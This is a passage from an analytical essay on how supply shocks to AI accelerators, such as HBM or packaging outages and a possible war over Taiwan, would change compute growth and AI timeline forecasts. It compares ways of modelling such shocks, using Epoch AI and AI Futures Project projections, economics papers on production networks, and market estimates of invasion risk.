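Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. On those forecasts, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at close to its old pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

If past growth continues, AI is projected to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slower compute growth, the projected date is 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

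The slight curve in the Llama and Qwen data could make the delays much longer. If γ falls as compute grows, each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay for one-week tasks increases from two years to seven.

These dates are no longer good forecasts. The spending figures were already more than a year old by late 2026, and companies have raised their spending sharply since then. The 2029 date also relies on the old seven-month doubling time, but more recent estimates are closer to four months. The comparison between the two paths is still useful. A slowdown that starts in 2028 and lasts can delay a milestone by years, while the 30% shock delays it by a month or two.

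### A brief shock in the same equations

The formula works better for a slowdown lasting years because it describes the growth rate that algorithms eventually settle into. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to that rate because they estimate that algorithms cover half the distance to it within months. But a six-month shock would fall mostly within that transition.

The second equation can still describe it. Suppose λ and β are both 1, which makes their ratio close to the 0.95 that the paper cites for OpenAI. Then A is proportional to the total experiment compute a laboratory has ever used. Suppose also that the laboratory's compute follows the world total, and that the shares for training and experiments stay constant.

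When the 30% shock ends, the laboratory has 11% less compute than planned, but its algorithms are only about 2% less efficient than they would have been, because they build on years of earlier experiments. The efficiency gap widens to about 5% over the following year, as the laboratory does less experimentation each month than planned, and then starts to close.

| | When the shock ends | One year later | Two years later |
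|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in installed compute | 1.5 months | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
| Delay in effective compute | 0.9 months | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |

The long-run formula would give the first row for both, so it overstates the immediate effect on capabilities and understates the later one. The difference is less than a month.

A supply shock may not affect published capabilities until the following year, which is later than the table suggests. Laboratories need time to install chips, train a model and release it, and a laboratory that cut experiments to protect a training run would shift the delay to later models.

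### Chip supply in Epoch's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, will probably be feasible by 2030. The estimate accounts for limits on electric power, chips, data, and the time signals take to travel during training. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first and chips second.

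For chips, it projected that GPU die production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with its projections for CoWoS packaging and HBM. After accounting for competition between laboratories and for chips used to serve customers, it estimated that one laboratory would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training in the central case, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate would be enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

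In the projection's central case, there are enough chips for a run 4.5 times as large as the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. A laboratory could therefore lose more than three-quarters of them before a shortage of chips, rather than power, prevented a run of the headline size. At the bottom of the range, there are enough chips for only half such a run, so any further loss would directly reduce the size of the run that was possible. Whether a supply shock has no effect or its full effect in the projection therefore depends on how fast the factories expanded beforehand.

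The chip calculation includes uncertainty about how fast production expands, but not outages. Production grows smoothly at a high or low rate, and packaging and memory grow at similar rates, so the calculation can't show what happens when a memory plant burns down while packaging keeps growing.

For the question Epoch was asking, this omission is small compared with the uncertainty already in the projection. The top of the range is 20 times the bottom, a gap equivalent to about 3.3 years of progress at 2.5-fold growth a year. The 30% shock is equivalent to 1.5 months. Better estimates of how fast factories will expand would improve such a projection far more than a detailed model of brief outages.

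### Chip supply in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons over effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in compute delays the predicted milestones. It also accounts for AI speeding up research.

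The model's description lists chip production as one of several reasons growth might slow, along with investment, energy and the supply of researchers. AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, confirmed in a reply to readers that the model's projected growth in compute and human labour slows over time. Compared with the group's earlier model, slower growth in these two inputs delayed a similar coding milestone by about a year. Including experiment compute as an input to research added about another year.

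A gradual slowdown is a reasonable way to model factories that take years to build, but not a sudden loss followed by a recovery. A forecaster could model such a loss by lowering the compute path for a few quarters, but would first have to decide whether output later returns to its old path or only to its old growth rate. As the machine halt shows, that choice can matter more than the size of the initial loss.

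The next update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), changed the forecasts for reasons unrelated to chip supply. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were new METR results and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, about four months instead of five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

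Each forecaster moved his median by about a year and a half in one quarter, while HBM was sold out and memory prices were climbing steeply. That shift is about 12 times the delay from the 30% shock, which helps explain why a forecaster might spend little effort on modelling such shocks. Their average effect still isn't zero, because losing chips nearly always moves a forecast later, whereas new benchmark results can move it either way.

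The faster trend also casts doubt on the proportional link between compute and capabilities. A four-month doubling time means capabilities grow eightfold a year, but OpenAI's R&D compute only about tripled in 2025. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and capabilities had grown at almost the same rate.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suggested that time horizons have grown faster recently because in 2024 companies began rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They can't keep increasing it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so growth in time horizons may fall back towards its earlier rate. If he is right, the earlier link between compute and time horizons would become more useful again. Otherwise, recent progress depends less on total compute than the formula implies,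 and a chip shock would cause a shorter delay.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, offers another way to include supply limits. It puts adjustment costs on compute, so faster expansion is more expensive. After a shock, such costs would stop a model from replacing every lost chip immediately just because buyers had the money. But a single adjustment cost for all compute wouldn't distinguish a packaging line that takes months to rebuild from a memory fab that takes years.

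### Software progress with fewer new chips

All these delays could be overestimates if AI starts to improve its own software quickly. In most simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the progress towards highly capable AI comes from software. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without more chips, a shortage might hardly slow them.

Experiments would still need chips. In the AI Futures Model, faster coding helps less and less because limited experiment compute holds research back. Software therefore makes progress less dependent on chips only if AI also gets better at choosing experiments, or moves to research that needs fewer of them. Lifland thinks a move to such research might speed up progress, but the model doesn't include it.

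Forecasters disagree about whether software could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that software progress speeds up after AI has fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Model covers a narrower case, in which only the choice and interpretation of experiments improve. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, but with median settings each takes 20% longer. Both results rely heavily on guesses, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume this kind of acceleration doesn't happen, so their formula applies only until it begins.

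The effect of a shock would depend on when it struck. Before AI automates research, losing chips slows both training and experiments, which delays the start of any acceleration. Afterwards, a fast enough acceleration would rely mostly on chips already installed. Forethought gives about a 40% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into four months. Installed compute would normally grow by about 36% in that time, so even if every accelerator factory stopped when the acceleration began, AI companies would still have about three-quarters of the compute they had expected at the end of the four months. If software progress instead slowed down before reaching superintelligence, further gains would again depend on new chips, and a long shortage could delay those gains by years.

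## Many small shocks or one catastrophe in a timeline model

Losing 30% of accelerator output for six months delays installed compute by about 1.5 months, and later growth erases most of that delay. Losing Taiwan's fabs could delay it by years. A forecaster with limited time might therefore model only the loss of Taiwan. That works if partial shocks don't add up to a much longer delay and rarely leave lasting damage.

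### Three designs

The simplest design is a catastrophe branch, in which each simulated future has some chance of a catastrophe that puts compute on a much lower path. A more detailed design is a shock process, which generates partial shocks with random dates, sizes and durations, and uses the minimum rule to convert them into lost accelerators. The remaining option is a wider growth range, which includes no events and only adds uncertainty about how fast compute grows.

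*Compute Forecast Model Sketch*, an untested outline of a forecasting model, includes two versions of the catastrophe branch. One is a "disruption case" with a 5% probability, in which a major supply shock cuts advanced fab capacity by 50% to 70% and effective compute in 2030 is 25 times lower than in the base case. A 70% cut in capacity would reduce chip production only about 3.3-fold, so most of that gap is unexplained.

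The other version is code in which the chance of a disruption in Taiwan rises by two percentage points a year, to 12% in 2030. A comment in the code puts the loss at 20% to 80% of capacity, but the code draws the loss from a distribution with an average of 20%, and more than half the draws are below that. As a result, the modelled disruption is usually milder than a fire at a packaging plant, and the expected loss of chip production in 2030 is only 2.4% (0.12 × 0.2). The code also makes a separate draw for each year, so a fab that is gone in 2028 can be back in 2029. Both mistakes are easy to fix.

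The same code models ASML's output as growing by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. ASML's planned 30% increase for 2027 is more than seven standard deviations above that average. A range can easily be too narrow to cover ordinary growth, even before anyone widens it to allow for accidents.

### An illustrative five years

Suppose output grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier delay calculations. All the other numbers in this example are invented.

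In the shock process, a shock arrives every two years on average and removes 30% of output for six months. Accelerator makers are then in a shock a quarter of the time, so they lose 7.5% of their output on average (0.3 × 0.25). Installed compute starts with no shortfall and approaches that level gradually:

average shortfall after t years = 7.5% × (1 − e^(−0.916t))

This gives 4.5% after one year, 6.3% after two and 7.4% after five. The average over the five years is about 6%, equivalent to a delay of 0.8 months. At the end of the fifth year, the delay averages about one month.

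The delays from successive shocks don't simply add up, because by the fifth year the chips lost in the first are a tiny fraction of all the chips in use. Adding the delays would overstate the total at almost four months (an average of 2.5 shocks in five years × 1.5 months each). If the shocks came exactly two years apart, the delay would eventually swing between 1.8 months just after a shock and 0.4 months just before the next one.

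Adding up the delays would be roughly right for shocks that stop factories from expanding. If output stayed flat for three months every two years and then resumed growing at its old rate, each pause would delay all later output by another three months. After five years, output would be about 7.5 months behind.

For the catastrophe branch, suppose there is a 3% chance each year of an event that delays compute by three years. The chance of at least one such event in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, so the average delay is 0.14 × 36 months, or about five months. The median delay is zero, because no such event happens in 86% of futures.

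For the wider growth range, suppose compute is equally likely to grow 2.2-fold, 2.5-fold or 2.84-fold a year. It would take 5.8, 5.0 or 4.4 years, respectively, to reach the level expected in five years.

| Design | Average delay after five years | Median delay | Can the milestone come early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock process | 1 month | About 1 month | No |
| Catastrophe branch | 5 months | 0 | No |
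| Wider growth range | 0.8 months | 0 | Yes, by seven months |

The growth range gives nearly the same average as the shock process, but its individual futures don't behave like supply shocks. In a third of them, compute arrives seven months early, which no fire or strike could cause. In another third, the gap keeps widening, when it should shrink after repairs. A forecaster who only wanted the right average could instead lower growth from 2.5-fold to 2.46-fold a year, a change far too small to see in chip sales data.

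### When a catastrophe moves the median

The median delay of zero can mislead because forecasters usually publish a milestone's median date, which can move even if most futures contain no delay. How far it moves depends on how uncertain the date already was. The table shows the effect of adding the 3% yearly risk to a milestone five years away, assuming its date is normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the date without a catastrophe | Median moves by | Average moves by |
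|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6 months | About 5 months |
| 1 year | 2.1 months | About 5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | About 5 months |

If the forecaster is nearly certain of the date, the catastrophe adds a separate bump to the forecast distribution three years later and barely moves the median. But AI timelines typically spread over many years, so the delayed scenarios overlap with the rest and make the median later by most of the average delay.

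Average compute is a poor way to report the effect of a disruption because the optimistic scenarios dominate the average. In the scenario version of *Compute Forecast Model Sketch*, removing the disruption case would raise average compute in 2030 by only about 5%, even though compute in that case is one twenty-fifth of the base case. Even a case with no compute at all would hardly change the average.

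### Shocks in the same quarter

So far, we have considered each shock alone. Suppose HBM supply falls by 30% and packaging capacity by 20%. Under the minimum rule, the total loss depends on whether they fall at the same time.

| | HBM falls 30% alone | Packaging falls 20% alone | Total if in different quarters | Total if in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare packaging | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
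| Packaging enough for 115 accelerators, HBM for 100 | 30% | 8% | 38% | 30% |

(The losses are percentages of one quarter's normal accelerator output. Some of the accelerators lost to a packaging outage could be made later.)

Shocks to different inputs do less damage if they coincide than if they happen at different times. When HBM is already 30% short, losing a fifth of the packaging lines doesn't reduce output further, because those lines would have had nothing to package. A model that added the two losses in the same quarter would count the loss of 20% of output twice.

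Two shocks to the same input reduce output more if they happen at the same time. Suppose other inputs limit output to 100 accelerators a quarter, and packaging can handle 115. If packaging loses 15% of its capacity in each of two separate quarters, output falls by about 2% each time. If both losses happen in one quarter, packaging can handle only 80.5 accelerators, and output falls by 19.5%. The spare capacity absorbs most of each smaller loss but only part of the combined one. Buffer stocks also help more when shocks are separate, because suppliers can refill them in between.

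The ability to outbid others has a similar threshold. If frontier laboratories take 43% of new chips and can outbid everyone else, they can keep their full supply through two separate 40% losses of accelerator output, but they would lose more than half of their new chips in a single 80% loss. A forecaster who draws every shock independently will miss this kind of loss, even with the right average number of shocks.

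Clustering shocks in time makes the worst years worse but doesn't change the long-run average shortfall. Two six-month shocks in a row would leave installed compute 18% short, a delay of 2.6 months, compared with 1.5 months for a single shock.

### What production networks add

A standard reason economists give for ignoring small shocks is that independent ones should average out. In an economy of n equal, unconnected sectors, total fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 sectors, they would be a tenth as large as in any one sector.

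Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that shocks can fail to average out when sectors buy from each other. They still average out if every sector buys equally from every other, but if one sector supplies all the rest, a shock to it reaches them all, however many there are. In American data on 474 industries, a few suppliers were so central that fluctuations should shrink more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows. At that rate, an economy with 100 sectors would fluctuate at least half as much as an economy with one, although this extrapolates from a result about very large n.

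TSMC manufactures accelerators for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, so having four competing designers gives little protection against a shock to TSMC.

Acemoglu and colleagues assumed an elasticity of substitution of one, so their model leaves out most of the damage that a missing cheap part can cause. With this assumption, the model follows Hulten's theorem, which states that a small productivity shock to a sector changes total output in proportion to the sector's sales as a share of GDP. A 10% fall in productivity in a sector with sales worth 4% of GDP would reduce total output by about 0.4%.

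Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales worth about 4% of American GDP. A large loss of electricity would surely do more harm than an equally large loss of Walmart. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it is a straight-line approximation for small shocks. When inputs are hard to replace, each further percentage point lost reduces output by more than the last. Including this effect raised the estimated damage of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

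Their work also explains why a symmetric growth range is a poor substitute for shocks. Suppose there is enough packaging for 100 accelerators, and HBM is equally likely to be enough for 80 or 120. On average there is enough HBM for 100, but output averages only 90, because packaging limits it to 100 even when there is HBM for 120. A forecaster can capture this by making each input uncertain and then applying the minimum rule, instead of widening the range for accelerator output directly.

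Baqaee and Farhi also found that the effects of two shocks don't add up. The accelerator example is the most extreme case. In a milder case, with two inputs of equal cost and an elasticity of 0.2, a 30% cut in one input alone reduces output by 21%, and a 20% cut in the other alone reduces it by 13%. Both cuts together reduce output by 26%, less than the 34% sum of their separate effects.

The loss from a shock also depends on how much time has passed. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, compare the effects of a 5% shock to the roughly $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, after buyers and suppliers have adjusted, the shock costs about $25 billion. In the short run, it stops production of 5% of the final goods that need those chips, worth about $250 billion. In the medium run, chips move to the buyers who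 value them most, and the loss can fall anywhere between those two figures.

Rigid prices and contracts can prolong the short run. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that can't change their prices immediately after a shock, so some make losses and may default. One sector's failure can then reduce GDP by more than you would expect from the sector's share of it. This might matter for smaller suppliers of substrates or chemicals, but hardly for SK hynix or TSMC, given their current profits.

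Elliott and Jackson also show that expected short-run losses rise in proportion to the number of inputs when each input has a small, independent chance of failing. If accelerators had 25 irreplaceable inputs, each with a 2% chance of failing each year, one would fail every two years on average, as often as the shocks in the example. They describe frequent small disruptions as "death-by-a-thousand-cuts" and suggest that these disruptions may cost the world economy percentage points of GDP.

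Cuts to accelerator output have been much shallower than that. In the cases covered earlier, stocks, other suppliers or outbidding other buyers usually prevented a visible loss, and no known accident has removed 30% of accelerator output for six months. One such shock every two years is therefore a pessimistic assumption, and it still adds only about a month to the timeline.

### Causes that hit several inputs

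Independent draws are most misleading when a single event can reach several inputs. The table gives the main candidates.

| Cause | Inputs at risk together | Inputs likely to survive at first |
|---|---|---|
| War or blockade around Taiwan | Logic wafers, CoWoS, Micron's Taiwanese memory, base dies for SK hynix's HBM4, Taiwanese substrates and servers | Korean DRAM, ASML's factories |
| War in Korea | About four-fifths of HBM, Samsung's logic chips | TSMC, ASML, Micron |
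| Large earthquake in southern Taiwan | Logic wafers, CoWoS | Korean HBM, packaging in northern Taiwan |
| Large earthquake in Japan | Photoresist, substrate film, glass cloth, silicon wafers, some of Micron's memory | TSMC and Korean fabs, until stocks run out |
| Japanese export controls | Photoresist, hydrogen fluoride, possibly film and glass cloth | Inputs from other countries |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Helium, and fuel for power stations in Taiwan and South Korea | Lithography machines, most chemicals |

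A local disaster can reduce output well beyond the area it hits. Elliott and Jackson note that the 2011 earthquake in Japan lowered the country's growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points, of which the disaster area itself accounted for less than 0.1. They list a drought in Taiwan, a fire at a chip plant, slow equipment deliveries and a pandemic surge in demand as simultaneous causes of the 2021 chip shortage. The drought and the fire were unrelated, but they did more damage because demand had already used up the slack.

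Energy is probably the most neglected common cause. The war with Iran stopped Qatar's helium and liquefied natural gas at the same time, and Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their fuel. TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reported in June that the long disruption at Hormuz had drawn down energy inventories worldwide. A fab with six months of helium would still stop if its government rationed electricity. No large chipmaker appears to have stopped for this reason in 2026, but a model with a separate random draw for each material would never produce a combined helium and energy shortage.

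Wars can also make other wars more likely. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran, though it doesn't estimate the probability. It also notes that missile defences had moved from South Korea to the Gulf. Treating a Hormuz closure, a Korean war and a Taiwan war as independent events assumes that the United States can respond to each as if the others weren't happening.

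One country's export controls can provoke another's. If the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines and China responded by limiting exports of rare earths, the two shocks would arrive within weeks of each other. They might hit different countries' fabs, so a model of world output would need to track what each country's fabs lost.

### What would stop with Taiwan

A catastrophe branch for Taiwan must not count the same losses twice. If Taiwan's logic wafers and CoWoS were lost, also losing base dies and Micron's memory there would hardly reduce accelerator output further at first, and a separate HBM shock in the same year would change almost nothing.

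The surviving inputs would matter more during the recovery. Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona site could make some logic chips, but to expand they would need packaging lines, ASML's machines and Korean memory. A subsequent Korean war or EUV shortage could lengthen the recovery considerably. The model should let later shocks delay rebuilding, but should not subtract output that the loss of Taiwan has already removed.

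On recovery time, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, another forum post, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a forecast, made in a discussion, that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The table treats each recovery time as the delay in compute and shows how this range affects the average delay over five years.

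| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 20-month delay | Three-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 month | 1.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 3% | 2.8 months | 5.1 months | 25 months |
| 6% | 5.3 months | 9.6 months | 48 months |

Even the mildest combination matches the whole stream of partial shocks in the example. The 15-year column seems unrealistic, since companies would redesign chips and build fabs elsewhere long before then. But 20 months and three years are both plausible, and finding out which is closer would improve a timeline model more than more work on strikes and power cuts.

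The war could also destroy installed compute, which the delay formula leaves out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if governments came to see AI as a military priority during the war, they might attack data centres as well as fabs. It also argues that the United States might keep much of its lead over China, because China also buys chips made in Taiwan and would probably lose access to American ones. World compute and the leading laboratory's compute could therefore change quite differently.

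### How likely a war over Taiwan is

American officials now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), because of delays in China's military preparations and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. The danger could grow after that if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again.

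*Where There Is No Will* (Hõbepappel, 2026), a brief from March, likewise judges an attack unlikely while purges have left China's top military body with only two men, neither of them free to concentrate on a war. Hõbepappel also considers the more worrying possibility that Xi Jinping removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred to prepare for 2035.

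Forecasting sites and betting markets put the chance of an invasion higher than the officials' language suggests. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 20% in July 2025 and 10% by November (casens, 2022). In May 2026, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32%. Traders on Polymarket gave a 7% chance of an invasion during 2026, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026), and 15.5% by the end of 2027, according to TradingPedia. The last column below gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each figure.

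| Forecast | Event | Probability | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 20% | 9% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion during 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |

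None of these forecasts deserves much trust on its own. The Metaculus figure halved in four months, and only 90 people had made forecasts about the blockade. Manifold uses play money. The Polymarket contract for 2027 had attracted less than $1 million in bets. All of them predate the October report on American officials' views.

Invasion forecasts also measure the wrong thing for a compute model, which needs the chance that the fabs stop producing. An invasion might fail quickly and leave the fabs intact, while a blockade could stop them without a landing. If half of all invasions destroyed the fabs or closed them for years, a 6% yearly chance of invasion would give the 3% in the example. The one-half share is a guess, and blockades would add to the 3%.

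A constant yearly chance of catastrophe is also a poor fit if the risk rises from 2028. Suppose the chance is 1% in 2027 and 4% a year afterwards. The chance of a catastrophe before mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, would then be about 3%, which would delay the milestone by about one month on average. For Lifland's median of mid-2030, the chance is about 11% and the average delay is nearly four months. People with shorter timelines therefore have less reason to model a catastrophe in Taiwan.

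### Forecasts that leave the war out

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters mostly ignore the risk of a war over Taiwan or assume that any war would be about AI. In AI 2027, China considers invading because America is ahead in computing power. In another scenario that the post criticises, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and only after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But China has wanted Taiwan for decades, and could act before its leaders pay serious attention to advanced AI.

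According to the post, a model may leave such events out, but forecasters should state the omission and estimate how likely the events are. The post criticizes the AI Futures Project in particular, whose "all-things-considered" forecasts didn't mention a conflict. That criticism seems fair, since an "all-things-considered" forecast should include even what the underlying model can't represent.

A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked more specifically for a version of the scenario's compute forecast in which America loses its supply from Taiwan. That version would be useful for questions about the race between countries, where the loss would change more than the date of a milestone.

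Adding the full market probability of a war to a forecast can overcorrect. That probability covers wars from every cause, so a forecaster who already expects AI progress to provoke a war in some futures would count those futures twice. Splitting the probability into wars that happen regardless of AI and wars that become more likely as AI advances would be better, though nobody has good data for the split.

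### What past growth already includes

Past growth took place amid shortages and accidents, so the trend already includes their effects. A forecaster who extends the trend needs no correction for partial shocks if they continue at the same rate.

Because the effects of each small shock fade, a steady stream of them lowers the level of installed compute but not its growth rate. In the example, the stream eventually keeps installed compute about 7.5% below a path without shocks. If the historical data already contain the same stream, today's compute is already about 7.5% below where it might have been, and the extrapolation carries that shortfall forward. Subtracting it again would wrongly add a month of delay.

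A correction makes sense only if shocks become more frequent or more damaging. This could happen because HBM and packaging have less slack than most inputs had in the past, AI companies have fewer other users left to outbid, and governments increasingly use export controls. But if the average loss doubled from 7.5% to 15% of output, the extra delay would eventually be only about 1.1 months.

Large losses are different because extrapolating the trend can't account for them. No year since 2022 included a six-month closure of a major HBM site, let alone the loss of Korea or Taiwan.

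### Separate shocks or a single scenario

The case for a single catastrophe branch is fairly strong for forecasts measured in years. Brief shocks add about a month under pessimistic assumptions, while Taiwan adds anywhere from one month to more than nine under plausible ones. Modelling many small shocks would also require a probability, size and duration for each input, and a correlation for each pair of inputs. With 25 inputs, that means 75 guesses plus 300 correlations. The output would look precise but mostly reflect the forecaster's guesses.

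However, partial shocks are in one respect easier to estimate than a war. Earthquakes, fires and strikes happen often enough to leave a record, while the People's Republic has never invaded Taiwan. The lack of data on an invasion isn't a reason to ignore the better data on smaller shocks. But in most of the recorded shocks, accelerator output fell little, which supports leaving them out of the model.

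The length of some shocks is a better reason to model them separately. A packaging plant might take six to 12 months to replace, while lost production of EUV machines at ASML could leave chip production behind schedule for years. If there were a 5% chance each year of a one-year halt in machine deliveries, the chance of at least one halt over five years would be 23%. Each halt would eventually delay compute by up to 12 months, so the average eventual delay would be up to 2.7 months. That is more than the delay from all the brief outages combined, although AI companies could avoid some of it by taking capacity from phones and PCs. A catastrophe branch for Taiwan would leave out this delay, and a growth range would include it only if slow growth were more likely than fast growth.

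The catastrophe branch should also cover events outside Taiwan, since a long Korean war or loss of EUV servicing could do similar damage. A forecaster could define the branch by its effect, for example as any event that removes more than half of accelerator output for at least a year, and estimate one combined probability for all such events. Events in Taiwan would account for most of that probability.

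With that definition, a timeline model could include only a catastrophe branch and a simple probability that factory expansion stalls. Modeling the full process of brief shocks would be worth the effort for a shorter forecast. In a forecast of how much compute a laboratory will have next spring, for example, an 11% shortfall matters because growth won't have time to erase it.
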